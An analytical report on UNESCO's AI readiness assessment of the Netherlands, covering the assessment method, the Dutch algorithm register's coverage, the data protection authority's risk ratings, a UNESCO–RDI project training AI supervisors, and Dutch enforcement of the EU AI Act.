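# UNESCO's AI Readiness Assessment of the Netherlands

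## How UNESCO assesses a country and how the Dutch assessment was made

The Netherlands Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report examines how well Dutch law, institutions, education, business and infrastructure equip the country to use artificial intelligence (AI) ethically. UNESCO, the United Nations organisation for education, science and culture, published it in 2025. TNO Vector, part of the Dutch research organisation TNO, did the research for the Ministry of Education, Culture and Science (OCW) and the Ministry of the Interior (BZK), and held workshops with experts in 2024. The researchers followed UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), a questionnaire that any member state can use, and reached a broadly favourable conclusion.

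### The Recommendation and the questionnaire

The RAM supports the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, adopted on 23 November 2021. According to the Nederlandse Unesco Commissie's brochure *Unesco's Aanbeveling over De ethiek van kunstmatige intelligentie*, the Netherlands is one of the 193 countries that backed it. In the preamble, UNESCO (2021) cited AI's good and bad effects on societies, the environment and the human mind as a reason for the Recommendation. The text sets out values and principles based on human rights and dignity, and applies them in policy guidance for eleven areas, including gender and the environment. It does not bind the states that adopted it and is not a treaty, although many accounts, including some of UNESCO's own, say that countries "signed" it.

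The Recommendation is not binding, so it depends on governments that are able and willing to act on it. In paragraph 49, UNESCO acknowledged that countries would be at different stages of readiness, called readiness "a dynamic status", and undertook to develop a method by which "interested Member States" could find out where they stood. Assessment is therefore voluntary, and it describes a country at one moment.

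UNESCO's secretariat drafted the method from desk research. A group of more than 20 outside experts then split into five sub-groups and reviewed the draft one dimension at a time. UNESCO launched the method in Prague in December 2022 and published it as the *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023). It opens with five general questions, such as which ministries are responsible for AI and whether the government tells people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them in a public service. The other questions are grouped into five dimensions. The counts below leave out the general questions and all follow-up questions.

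| Dimension | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 15 | Existence of a national AI strategy; rules on redress for harm from AI systems; score on a cybersecurity index |
| Social and cultural | 18 | Gender gap in internet use; public trust in AI; policy on the environmental impact of AI |
| Scientific and educational | 31 | Publications on AI ethics per capita; AI-related PhDs per capita; AI ethics courses for the general public |
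| Economic | 9 | Share of job vacancies that require AI skills; company spending on AI services; strategy for the effects of AI on work |
| Technical and infrastructural | 20 | Average broadband speed; data centres per capita; involvement in setting AI standards |

For most of the legal indicators, which are qualitative, the assessors first state whether a law or policy exists. If none exists, they state whether one is on the way. If one exists, they name it, link to it and answer follow-up questions, the first of which is nearly always whether anyone has assessed how well the measure works. The national AI strategy alone has ten follow-ups, including whether the strategy has a budget, whether it includes a detailed implementation plan, and whether its drafters consulted business and civil society. A government that has only published a strategy will struggle with these questions. On procurement,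 UNESCO asks whether a government body needs special approval before it buys an AI system, and on accountability, whether regulators or courts can demand information about a system's inner workings.

Most figures for the quantitative indicators already exist in public datasets from bodies such as the World Bank and the International Telecommunication Union, and UNESCO fills in some of them in advance. Some indicators are rough proxies. One measure of AI talent, for example, is the per capita number of "Kaggle grandmasters", people who hold the top rank on a website for data science competitions.

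UNESCO wrote one questionnaire for the whole world, and parts of it reveal little about a rich EU member state. The technical dimension, for example, includes indicators for access to electricity and coverage by at least a 3G mobile network, neither of which is in doubt in the Netherlands. The legal dimension includes eleven follow-up questions about data protection, covering matters such as data minimisation, impact assessments and special rules for sensitive information. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation settles most of these in the same way for all member states, so good answers reflect EU membership as much as Dutch policy.

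The method also produces no overall score. UNESCO provides no weights, pass mark or formula for combining the answers, and it states that the aim is not to rank countries. A team may leave questions unanswered as long as it covers every category, and it may use local data where an international dataset omits the country, even if the figures are not fully comparable. This flexibility suits a tool meant to start policy discussions, but it makes country reports hard to compare. A phrase such as "scores well" can only express a judgement or refer to a country's place in another organisation's index.

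### Who does the work and what comes out

In an annex for its field offices, UNESCO gives an example procedure that each country can adapt to its circumstances and budget. The first task is to secure high-level political support, so that the researchers can get what they need from government agencies. Meanwhile, UNESCO sets up a National Stakeholder Team, ideally with members from its regional office, the country's UNESCO commission, the ministry in charge of AI, other ministries, universities, civil society and business. UNESCO then trains the team at a national launch event, where the participants agree on a plan. The team may meet again halfway through to discuss missing data. It presents a draft report to a wider group at a final workshop.

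The text is less clear about who leads the assessment. In the main part, UNESCO writes that an independent consultant or research organisation will conduct it with the support of the stakeholder team. In the annex, the stakeholder team leads, and a consultant "could be hired" to coordinate its work and pull the results together. The difference matters because government officials sit on the team, and under the annex's description they would be among the assessors instead of helping an outside one.

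The assessment produces a country report and a roadmap. The report summarizes where the country stands on each dimension and what it is already doing. The roadmap, which UNESCO draws up in consultation with the country, suggests which institutions to build or strengthen, but the government is not obliged to follow it. UNESCO publishes the results on its online observatory, and a government can ask for a new assessment later to measure its progress.

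### The Dutch procedure

TNO Vector's *The Netherlands scores well on UNESCO recommendation for ethical use of AI* (6 May 2025) is the fullest public account of how the Dutch assessment was made. The researchers collected, processed and analysed data on about a hundred qualitative and quantitative indicators. UNESCO's questionnaire has 93 by the count above, or 98 with the general questions, so TNO Vector seems to have covered roughly all of it. The researchers could also draw on years of TNO research into digital policy, and one of them, Wouter van der Bij, called this ability to combine earlier findings the crucial factor.

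The data were one basis for the report's recommendations. Consultation was another. TNO Vector held two workshops in 2024, recorded the participants' views and expectations, and brought forward recommendations afterwards. Those consulted included representatives of:

- UNESCO;
- the ministries of OCW, BZK and Economic Affairs (EZ);
- the universities of Leiden, Utrecht and Amsterdam, and The Hague University of Applied Sciences;
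- AIC4NL, a public-private coalition that promotes AI in the Netherlands, and the employers' organisation VNO-NCW;
- the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil society organisation;
- TNO itself.

This comes close to the mix UNESCO recommends, though it is weighted towards government, universities and business. Only one of the named organisations represents civil society. The list includes no trade unions or supervisory authorities, such as the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP), which coordinates oversight of algorithms. The list may be incomplete, since TNO Vector writes only that the consultations "included" these organisations.

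### How independent was it?

According to Van der Bij, TNO took its usual independent position when working with the Dutch government. His colleague Tom Barbereau, who led the research, called the result a "comprehensive and objective picture". These claims have some basis. TNO is a separate organisation with its own researchers, and many of the indicators come from international datasets that a ministry cannot easily influence. UNESCO's method also provides for officials to take part, so their presence at the workshops followed the rules.

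Still, the two ministries that commissioned the work had a direct interest in the outcome. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, describes their roles in *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on a survey and interviews from 2024. OCW is responsible for the Dutch position in UNESCO. BZK shares responsibility for government-wide AI policy with the ministries of Economic Affairs and of Justice and Security, and oversees the use of AI in the public sector. BZK therefore helped to commission an assessment of its own policy, and it also took part in the consultations that fed into the recommendations. Pieter Bots and Ronald Nijboer, advisers at the Dutch Council for Culture, write in *Van praktijk naar beleid*, an article in the Dutch cultural policy journal *Boekman*, that UNESCO carried out the study together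 with the ministries involved.

TNO does research on responsible AI, so it also has an interest in advice that calls for more of it. It was among the organisations consulted, and Van der Bij saw "great opportunities" to strengthen the recommendations through further research, such as DIVERSIFAIR, a project on bias in AI, and GPT-NL, a Dutch language model.

None of this shows that anyone distorted a finding, and there is no public evidence that a ministry changed the text. But TNO Vector does not explain who approved the final version or how it handled the ministries' comments. A separate research institute carried out the study, but the government being assessed commissioned it and took part, which makes it weaker than an outside audit. This is least a concern for the published statistics and most a concern for the recommendations, which drew directly on the participants' views.

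### Was it the first in Europe?

TNO Vector also writes that the Netherlands is the first European country to complete such a report. Chile was the first worldwide. UNESCO spent a year on that assessment with the Chilean government and a consultancy, and its report, *Chile* (2023), came out about two years before the Dutch one.

The available dates for Europe fit the claim. PMCG's *AI Readiness Country Report for Georgia and Ukraine* gives 3 September 2025 as the start date of the consultancy's project under contract with UNESCO, four months after TNO Vector announced that the Dutch report was complete. Georgia held its readiness forum only on 17 April 2026, according to PMCG's *Advancing Ethical AI Readiness in Georgia*. But these two later projects do not rule out an earlier one. UNESCO was already working in 2023 with European countries that it did not name, and TNO Vector gives no list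 of completed assessments to support its statement. Georgia and Ukraine are also outside the EU, so their dates do not help to test the narrower claim that the Netherlands was the first EU member state. Both claims are plausible, but both rely on TNO's own statements.

### A separate project, and the law behind it

While TNO Vector was working on the assessment, UNESCO was also running a project in the Netherlands on the supervision of AI. It had launched this project in October 2023 with the European Commission and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure (Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur, RDI), as the RDI announced in *Designing Institutional Frameworks for the Ethical Governance of AI in the Netherlands* (2023). The project and the assessment are easy to confuse because they overlapped in time and both invoked the Recommendation, and the partners in the supervision project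 hoped that it would help to develop "benchmarks for institutional readiness". But the two had different purposes, and the RDI was a partner only in the supervision project. TNO Vector does not mention the RDI among the organisations consulted for the assessment, and the European Commission's *Supervising Artificial Intelligence by Competent Authorities* does not include the assessment in its list of outputs. The closest connection is that the RDI falls under the Ministry of Economic Affairs, which sent representatives to TNO's consultations.

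The supervision project focused on preparing authorities for the AI Act, the EU regulation on AI, which has been in force since 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Unlike the Recommendation, the Act is binding, and its rules become stricter as the risk grows. It bans some practices, such as social scoring, and the first bans took effect in February 2025. High-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, remain legal but must meet strict requirements. Bots and Nijboer explain that the transparency duties require providers of generative AI to make sure people can identify its output as artificial. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the large models on which many different applications run. According to a document of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the AI Office within the European Commission enforces these rules. Most other enforcement is national,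 so every member state must designate competent authorities, including at least one market surveillance authority that can check AI systems on the market or in use and act against those that break the rules.

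## What the assessment found and how other evidence compares

The findings here come from published accounts of the assessment, mainly TNO Vector's May 2025 announcement, not from UNESCO's report itself. According to that announcement, the Netherlands plays a leading role in AI because of its robust legislation and its transparency. Other evidence largely supports the praise for Dutch rules and institutions but is less favourable on transparency. The Netherlands was early to set up a public register of government algorithms, but in 2024 the register held only a small share of the AI systems that central government bodies reported.

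### The findings and recommendations

TNO Vector writes that the Netherlands invested heavily in AI early on. The OECD dates the first national action plan for AI to 2019, which fits an early start but does not show how much the country spent. In Boekman, Bots and Nijboer cite the assessment for its overview of Dutch AI policy. They also list a 2022 strategy for the digital economy, a 2024 government-wide vision on generative AI and a 2025 digitalisation strategy.

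TNO Vector also credits the government with closely following the AI Act and the Framework Convention on AI of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Bots and Nijboer describe the convention as the first binding international treaty on AI and its signing in 2024 as a milestone. As with data protection, much of the alignment with EU rules comes with EU membership.

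Bots and Nijboer write that OCW, the ministry responsible for culture and one of the two that commissioned the assessment, has no explicit policy on AI in that field. The Recommendation does cover culture, and they mention its warning that language-processing systems can affect the nuances of human language.

The announcement singles out the central algorithm register, which TNO Vector says strengthens public trust in AI, but cites no survey or other measurement of that effect. It also says that the country's good position "does not mean that the Netherlands is ready".

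Much less is public about the recommendations. TNO Vector says only that they stress the need for continuous attention to AI governance. Neither its announcement nor the article in Boekman lists a specific recommendation, so readers can't use them to check whether the government has followed the advice.

### International rankings

TNO Vector supports its verdict with above-average scores in the United Nations' e-government indexes and in other rankings of cybersecurity and investment in AI research. The UN averages cover all member states, so a rich country can easily exceed them. The Netherlands scores below average among the smaller and mostly richer group of countries that the OECD compares. In its country note for the *Digital Government Outlook 2026*, the OECD gave the Netherlands 0.65 on its Digital Government Index, against an average of 0.70, and 0.49 on its index of open government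 data, against 0.53. Both scores had risen since the previous edition. The data cover 2023 and 2024, roughly the same period as TNO's research.

Neither index measures AI. The first covers the strategies, practices and monitoring behind digital government. The Netherlands fell furthest below the average on designing services around their users (0.56 against 0.71). The second covers policy on government data. The Netherlands scored 0.86 for access to data, well above the average of 0.67, but 0.11 for helping others to re-use the data, against an average of 0.40. The OECD gives no score for AI, but it agrees with TNO Vector on institutions. It describes the Dutch institutional framework for AI governance as "well-developed", citing the AP's coordinating directorate, the sectoral regulators and advisory bodies such as the ethics committee at the Ministry of Finance.

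A newer ranking by the business school IMD is more favourable. It places the Netherlands third in the world and first in Europe for digital and AI readiness, according to *Nederland scoort derde plaats op AI-readiness*, published by MKB-Nederland in November 2026. MKB-Nederland, which represents small and medium-sized businesses, attributes the ranking to the country's strength in knowledge, infrastructure and innovation. It used the result to argue for less burdensome regulation and more government purchasing of AI. The high ranking is compatible with the OECD's middling scores, which cover only government.

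MKB-Nederland adds that the Netherlands scores fairly high on regulating AI but much lower on the government's own use of AI and on cooperation with business. The country also dropped several places on AI adoption within a year. The IMD ranking therefore gives some support to TNO Vector's view of Dutch rules, but a good overall rank is weak evidence of how well public bodies apply them.

### What the algorithm register records

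The Dutch government launched its algorithm register in early 2022, partly in response to a motion in parliament, according to BZK's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a letter to parliament of 9 September. Public bodies use the register to publish descriptions of their algorithms, so that citizens can see where government relies on them. *Algorithm & AI Register* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, classes the initiative as non-binding.

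The register covers both AI systems and other algorithms. The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) explains the difference in *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024). An algorithm is any set of instructions that a computer carries out automatically, while an AI system learns its instructions from data. A decision tree that applies the legal rules for a benefit is an algorithm but not AI, because people wrote its instructions. The register sorts its entries into high-risk AI systems (category A), "impactful" algorithms (category B) and other algorithms.

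The Netherlands has had a public register of government algorithms since 2022, but its existence does not show how complete it is. Measuring coverage requires knowing how many algorithms public bodies have published and how many they should have published. The first number is on the register's website. The second is harder to obtain because every public body must first make an inventory of its algorithms and decide which category each belongs to.

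### How much the register covers

The Court of Audit came closest to a count for central government. It asked 70 organisations, chosen for their impact on citizens and businesses, to list the AI systems they were using, were testing or had tested in the past five years. All 70 responded, reporting 433 systems, of which 22 (5%) were in the register.

The 5% figure is a share of all 433 systems, including 167 running experiments and 141 systems that the organisations had already abandoned. Only 120 were in use. Even if all 22 registered systems were among those 120, the register would have covered just 18% of them. The main deadlines had also not passed. According to the Algemene Rekenkamer in 2024, the AI Act required registration of high-risk systems in use by 2026, and national policy required publication of all impactful AI systems by the end of 2025. The figure therefore does not mean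 that 95% of systems broke a rule or that only 5% of high-risk systems were public.

The count relies on answers from the organisations, which the auditors did not check for accuracy or completeness. The count also excludes military and national security systems, as well as AI that civil servants used on their own initiative. Some organisations may not have known about all the AI they were using. One told the auditors that suppliers increasingly build AI into ordinary software, so a buyer can acquire it without noticing.

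Risk classification is another problem. The organisations rated 30 of the 287 systems in use or under test as high-risk and 155 as minimal risk. Ewout Irrgang, the court's vice-president, warned in the English summary, *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), that organisations have an incentive to choose the lowest category because it spares them the stricter requirements. That choice can also reduce the number of systems they are expected to register, so an organisation could publish every system it labels high-risk and still leave out risky ones. For 155 of the 287 systems, the organisations had made no risk assessment or did not know whether they had.

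The register has since grown. BZK counted 675 entries on 1 January 2025, and the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 from 513 affiliated organisations on 5 June 2026. Growth peaked before the deadline at the end of 2025. The total rose by an average of 54 entries a month from July to December 2025, and by 27 a month over the next five months. The slowdown could mean that public bodies were running out of algorithms to register or that the pressure had eased, but the totals cannot show which.

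More than half the register's entries (757) were in the category "other algorithms", 653 were impactful algorithms, and 41 were high-risk AI systems. That last figure is not comparable with the 30 high-risk systems in the Court of Audit's study, because the register also covers municipalities, provinces and other local bodies.

Participation was uneven among these local bodies. Amsterdam had 69 entries, Utrecht 45 and The Hague 43, while Maastricht and Zwolle had joined but published nothing, and Gouda had not joined. Eleven of the twelve provinces had published at least one description, compared with two of the 25 regional public health services. A body with no entries may use no relevant algorithms, or may not have described them yet.

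Some ministries have given figures that do allow a rough measure of coverage:

- For justice and asylum, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (2025) reported in July 2025 that organisations had published three high-risk systems and had seven still to publish. For impactful algorithms, the figures were eleven and eleven.
- In June 2025 the Ministerie van Financiën counted 84 impactful algorithms at the tax administration, which had dealt with 39 of them. Because it grouped some together, this produced 35 entries.
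- The Ministerie van OCW had identified no high-risk systems, but some of its services had yet to finish their inventories. It planned to register all impactful algorithms by 1 July 2026, six months after the national deadline.

The Ministry of Defence called the register valuable but gave priority to the readiness of the armed forces. These letters date from around the time of TNO Vector's announcement or shortly after. They show that the ministries generally took the register seriously but were still working out what belonged in it.

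### The AP's reports and the cabinet's reply

The AP (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) considers insight into the algorithms in use a basic condition for democratic control. It based this advice largely on research into municipalities, but considers many of the conclusions valid for regional and national government too. Agencies once used their own discretion in carrying out policy. Algorithms now replace more of that discretion, which gives influence to the people who build them.

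The AP also reports twice a year on how well the country as a whole controls the risks of AI and algorithms. It rates each of nine areas as "on course", "needs attention", "needs heightened attention" or "insufficient progress". These ratings are the regulator's judgements, not statistical scores. The table combines ratings from *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025) and *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026).

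| Area | February 2025 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip on fast-changing technology | Heightened attention | Heightened attention | Heightened attention |
| Understanding and control of new risks | Heightened attention | Heightened attention | Heightened attention |
| National AI ecosystem | Attention | Attention | On course |
| Public trust, awareness and knowledge | On course | On course | On course |
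| Frameworks and powers for supervision | On course | Attention | Insufficient progress |
| Usable technical standards | Insufficient progress | Heightened attention | Insufficient progress |
| Registration and transparency | Heightened attention | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress |
| Sight of incidents and lessons learned | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress |
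| Governance, risk management and auditing | Heightened attention | Heightened attention | Heightened attention |

In February 2025 the AP agreed with part of TNO Vector's verdict, writing that the Netherlands was taking steps in the right direction with its frameworks for AI and algorithms. But it found that organisations registered too few applications to give an adequate view of the risky ones. This finding is hard to reconcile with a leading role in transparency, unless the Netherlands leads only in the sense that other countries do less.

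The cabinet did not dispute the finding. In BZK's reply of 21 August 2025, the state secretary said that registrations were rising fast but acknowledged that more work remained. The state secretary added that the Netherlands was among the first countries with such a register. Central government organisations had agreed to register at least their high-risk systems by the end of the year, and the state secretary was exploring whether to make registration compulsory.

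Less than three weeks later, BZK replied in its September letter that a legal duty was not appropriate for the time being. It preferred to turn its guidance on algorithms into a standard that independent auditors could use to test public bodies, whose leaders would then answer to elected councils. It also asked the government's internal auditor, the Auditdienst Rijk, to examine the quality and completeness of the register. That examination would address coverage directly if the auditors looked for missing algorithms as well as errors in the entries.

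The AP was not persuaded, writing in February 2026 that registration was barely compulsory, if at all, and that the public could therefore consult only a selection of algorithms. It called for registration to become compulsory for public organisations soon, but acknowledged that the organisations most open about their use of AI are often in the public sector, and that smaller organisations tend to lag because they lack staff.

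The AP's evidence partly supports TNO Vector on trust. The AP rated this area "on course" throughout, and it too sees a strong link between trust and transparency. Yet it called public trust "fragile" and reported continuing worries about privacy, discrimination and data security. The register may well help, but these ratings cannot isolate its effect.

Supervision's rating fell the most in the table. In February 2025, three months before TNO Vector's announcement, the AP rated the frameworks and powers for supervision "on course". A year later it rated them "insufficient progress", blaming delays in creating those powers and uncertainty about changes to the legislation. TNO held its workshops in 2024, so the researchers' favourable view of Dutch institutions was easier to defend when they formed it than by early 2026.

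## What UNESCO and the Dutch regulator did on AI supervision

The AP's rating for supervision fell mainly because legal powers were missing. UNESCO and the RDI had been working on the need for officials who know how to use such powers. Their project, Supervising AI by Competent Authorities, trained supervisors and produced case studies, tools and a volume of expert advice. The European Commission paid for it through the Technical Support Instrument, a programme that helps member states carry out reforms.

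### Who did what

At the launch in October 2023, the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure announced the following division of tasks:

- UNESCO would report on how authorities in Europe and elsewhere supervise AI, write case studies, collect best practices, train officials and explore ways to organise supervision. It would also help authorities apply its recommendations, a task the partners planned to reassess after a year.
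- The RDI would put UNESCO in touch with authorities in other EU countries, comment on drafts, help organise events and promote the results.
- The Commission would provide the technical support and help extend the project to other member states.

The RDI was therefore the main beneficiary and also contributed to the material. That is sensible for training, but it means the project was not an outside check on the RDI.

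The European Commission dates its support from December 2023 to December 2025 and divides the work into three phases: mapping how authorities supervise AI, training them with case studies and tools, and consulting outside experts and interest groups. According to *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024*, an overview by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, the mapping was to determine what the training would cover.

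By December 2025 the RDI was offering ten of the project's publications for download. They include case studies on an algorithm that determines unemployment benefits, a chatbot for public services and the labelling of AI-generated content. The partners also made a podcast, a board game called Red Flag Rising and a map of the steps towards compliance with the AI Act.

Most of the detailed advice came from an expert roundtable in Paris on 28 May 2025. UNESCO's *Capacity Building for Competent Authorities on AI* (2025), the programme for the event, lists Huub Janssen of the RDI as chair of the session on how authorities of different sizes could organise themselves and divide their resources. UNESCO had said the discussions would feed into a comprehensive report to guide authorities. In November it published *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* (2025), a collection of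 essays by participants. The essays express their writers' own opinions, so neither UNESCO nor the RDI has committed itself to the advice, some of which conflicts.

### Staff and skills

Kevin Zandermann of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, argues that supervisors should learn to judge how a model behaves where people use it, rather than wait until they fully understand its inner workings. His reason is that technical explanations have limits. One popular method for showing which parts of an input drive a model's decision gave nearly the same pictures for trained networks as for random, untrained ones.

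For this, Zandermann wants each authority to have a permanent unit of technical experts, lawyers and specialists in the relevant sector. A financial regulator's unit might notice that a bank's system has started rejecting more loans in a downturn, and would decide whether this is unlawful discrimination. The unit would need the power to open investigations and suspend unsafe systems. Outside experts would fill gaps in its knowledge. They would serve limited terms and disclose conflicts of interest.

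Skilled officials may still hesitate to act. Lucas Costa Dos Anjos of the Brazilian data protection authority writes that civil servants learn to value legal certainty, and that a failed experiment usually harms them more than a successful one helps them. His evidence comes from regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop or test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. Brazil's central bank received 52 proposals for its first sandbox and authorised seven. Dos Anjos sees this partly as a sign of institutional difficulty, though weak proposals could also explain it.

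Dos Anjos recommends a clear legal basis for experiments and protection from personal liability for officials who act in good faith. Authorities also need their own technical experts, or they will depend on the assessments of the companies they supervise. The Brazilian data protection authority limited its AI sandbox to three participants over twenty months. Dos Anjos interprets this as recognition that close supervision requires a lot of staff time.

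A Swedish case shows how quickly staff can run short. Håkan Burden and Susanne Stenberg of the research institute RISE ran two projects on ships that use AI for tasks such as docking. The Swedish Transport Agency, which supervises shipping, was a partner in the first but did not join the second, mainly because it had too few people available.

### Tools for supervisors

Zandermann's most ambitious proposal is continuous monitoring. High-risk systems would regularly send operating data to the supervisor, which would use software to look for signs of unfair outcomes, declining reliability or manipulation. Zandermann argues that a single check before release can't guarantee the safety of a system that later changes, and compares the approach to how central banks follow indicators of financial stress. But Zandermann cites no rule requiring companies to supply this data, and admits that money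 and access to companies' systems may limit what authorities can do.

A cheaper proposal is to build a library of past cases that records what failed, how the supervisor responded and whether the response worked. VigiBase, a World Health Organization database with more than 30 million reports of adverse drug reactions, is a well-developed model from medicine. The AI Incident Database holds just over 900 cases, and researchers have found its categories ambiguous and its reports incomplete.

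Burden and Stenberg advise authorities that take part in innovation projects to start small and to buy technical infrastructure only when they have a concrete need for it. In their second project, a ferry operator and a technology company tested a passenger ferry in Stockholm. The partners first compared wireless with wired transmission of steering commands to the engine room. Some information was lost, but the signals contained enough repetition to make the loss harmless. After seeing this result, the partners decided on a second trial, in which they operated the ferry remotely from Trondheim in Norway. For each trial, they gave the authority a safety case (a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the operation was safe enough) and published it so other companies could learn from it.

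This advice conflicts with Zandermann's less than it seems to, because the Swedish projects concerned products under development, while Zandermann writes mostly about systems already in use. The Swedish approach is easier for a new supervisor with a small budget to adopt, though, and it has been tried in practice. The main weakness of the evidence for it is that Burden and Stenberg were evaluating their own projects.

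Sandboxes get the most space in the volume. When the volume appeared, the AI Act required every member state to have at least one by 2 August 2026. Fabio Seferi, Antonino Rotolo and Marco Billi of EUSAiR, an EU project on sandboxes, propose a series of points at which the authority decides whether a system may move to the next stage. They also match services to a product's maturity on a nine-level scale. A company could get legal guidance starting at level 2 or 3, when it has little more than a concept, but its product would need to be at level 4 for testing in real-world conditions.

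The Datasphere Initiative counted 66 sandboxes for data, AI or technology worldwide. Lorrayne Porciuncula of the Initiative worries that the public may distrust sandboxes, suspecting that they give companies lenient treatment. Porciuncula recommends involving civil society in the design and publishing a final report on how the authority protected the public's interests.

### Coordination between regulators

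An AI system can fall under several laws at once, and so under several regulators. Seferi, Rotolo and Billi listed ten services that a sandbox should offer and found existing or planned EU facilities that could help with nine of them. The exception was compliance with other EU and national laws, including the involvement of data protection authorities. Supervisors will have to arrange this themselves. This matters in the Netherlands, where several regulators are to share AI supervision.

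The Swedish projects offer one modest solution, in which two maritime authorities signed a statement of intent to investigate trials of remote pilotage together. This let shipping companies know that the two were cooperating. UNESCO also recommends learning from peers, and cites the European Working Group of Competent Authorities on AI and a Nordic-Baltic group as examples of how shared experience speeds up preparation.

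### Which advice can be checked?

Much of the volume consists of appeals to trust, openness and a culture of learning, which almost any authority could claim to have followed. Some recommendations are specific enough for an outsider to check whether an authority has followed them. The last two in the table come from Tereza Zoumpalova of The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance.

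| Recommendation | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Appoint an official to lead AI oversight | Whether the authority has named one |
| Keep a library of past cases | Whether entries record the response and its outcome |
| Give the monitoring unit enforcement powers | Whether its mandate lets it open investigations and suspend systems |
| Protect officials who experiment in good faith | Whether the law limits their personal liability |
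| Report publicly on each sandbox | Whether the authority has published a final report |
| Make it easy to complain | Whether there is a web portal and a help desk |
| Prepare for serious incidents | Whether a plan states what triggers it and who coordinates |

Most of these tests establish only that a measure exists, and a complaints portal can exist without anyone reading the complaints.

### A training case: the deepfake and the stock market

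The project's training relied heavily on case exercises. The first set appears in *Enhancing Governance Use Cases For Supervisory Authorities* (Fernandez, 2024) and has ten cases, including AI Credit, RemoteExam and Vote Guard. Participants review a case, answer general and then additional questions, and finally consider the broader lessons. Each case comes with a list of legal provisions they may have overlooked.

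A second set includes Faux-Face, a fictional tool for making realistic deepfakes. In the scenario, a deepfake shows a well-known public figure announcing a stock market crash. Investors panic and sell, which disrupts the market. Zoumpalova uses the case to explain what a supervisor should do.

The supervisor has to judge how far the danger has developed. In Zoumpalova's classification, a hazard has not yet caused harm, an incident causes limited harm, an emergency overwhelms the normal response, and a crisis spreads across borders and destabilises societies. Faux-Face was a hazard as soon as it existed. The panic selling turned it into an incident, and contagion in the financial markets could make it an emergency or worse. An authority that acts at the hazard stage can still prevent the harm.

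The authority must also work out which rules apply. Zoumpalova treats Faux-Face as a transparency matter rather than a banned practice. Article 50 of the AI Act requires AI-generated or manipulated images, audio and video to carry a mark that software can read. The authority would investigate whether Faux-Face marked its output. If it did not, the authority could order the provider to correct this or, in a more serious case, take the system off the market.

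This answer is sound but incomplete. A mark that only software can read warns viewers only if a platform detects it and displays a label. An order to the provider also comes too late for investors who have already sold, and it does not apply to whoever made the video.

It is also unclear whether the provider had to report the incident. The duty that Zoumpalova describes applies to high-risk systems, which are either part of certain regulated products or appear on a list of sensitive uses, such as credit scoring. A general deepfake tool does not obviously belong to either group. The Act also requires the harm to be serious, which means death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Lawyers could argue over whether trading losses count as harm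 to property. Even without a report, the authority might well hear about Faux-Face from the news or from a complaint, which the Act allows anyone to file.

The reporting duty fits MedAIPro, another case in the same set, much better. MedAIPro is a medical system that misdiagnoses some conditions, and Zoumpalova gives medical AI as an example of high-risk use. If a wrong diagnosis seriously harmed a patient, the provider would have to tell the authority without undue delay, and within ten days if the patient died. It would then have to investigate and take corrective action. In the scenario, former engineers reveal anonymously that the company rushed testing to meet a deadline. A provider has little reason to volunteer such a fact, so Zoumpalova wants supervisors to set up protected channels for whistleblowers.

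### What the project achieved

According to the European Commission, more than 700 civil servants from over 15 member states attended training in person. Eight specialised modules drew more than 200 registrations, though one person could register for several modules. All participants who gave feedback said the case exercises improved their understanding of key concepts, and 97% said the training met their needs and expectations. The Commission concludes that the project achieved its planned results.

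The attendance figures show considerable reach for a project that began with one Dutch regulator, although the Commission does not say how many of the 700 participants were Dutch. The percentages are weaker evidence because the Commission does not say how many people responded, and those who liked a course may be more likely to fill in the form. More importantly, participants rated the training and their own understanding, not how well they supervise AI. A better test would give officials the same unfamiliar case before and after the course and compare their answers with those of experts. Later, evaluators could check how long authorities take to handle complaints and whether courts uphold their decisions.

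Many participants may also have had little chance to apply what they learned. Pinto (2025) notes in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* that some member states had still not formally designated their authorities a week before the deadline of 2 August 2025. Training can prepare officials for their role, but they also need the legal power to demand documents or impose fines.

The project's most lasting product may be the Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities, which the Commission says it helped to create. UNESCO launched the network at a forum in Bangkok in June 2025 (Media Rights Agenda, *UNESCO Launches Networks to Advance Ethical Artificial Intelligence, Public Participation*). Luxembourg's data protection authority attended a closed session there, where members discussed their priorities and future direction (CNPD, 2025). The Saudi Data and AI Authority has since joined (Alriyadh Daily,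 *Saudi Arabia Joins UNESCO Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities*). UNESCO was still recruiting after the project ended, and on 31 March 2026 it supported an information session for authorities in Gabon (SUFE, *Strengthening AI Governance in Africa*, 2026).

Members outside the EU do not enforce the AI Act, so they can offer the RDI few precedents for interpreting it, but they can still share records of what went wrong and how they responded. Zandermann suggests that UNESCO or the OECD could coordinate a worldwide exchange of such records, and the network would be an obvious place to start.

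## How the Netherlands plans to enforce the EU AI Act

The Dutch government volunteered for UNESCO's assessment and is free to ignore its recommendations, but it must comply with the AI Act. As an EU regulation, the act applies directly to companies and public bodies in every member state, without national legislation. The Netherlands still needs a law to enforce it, because each member state must name its own supervisors and give them powers. The Netherlands missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming them, and the cabinet did not publish a draft of the implementation act until 20 April 2026.

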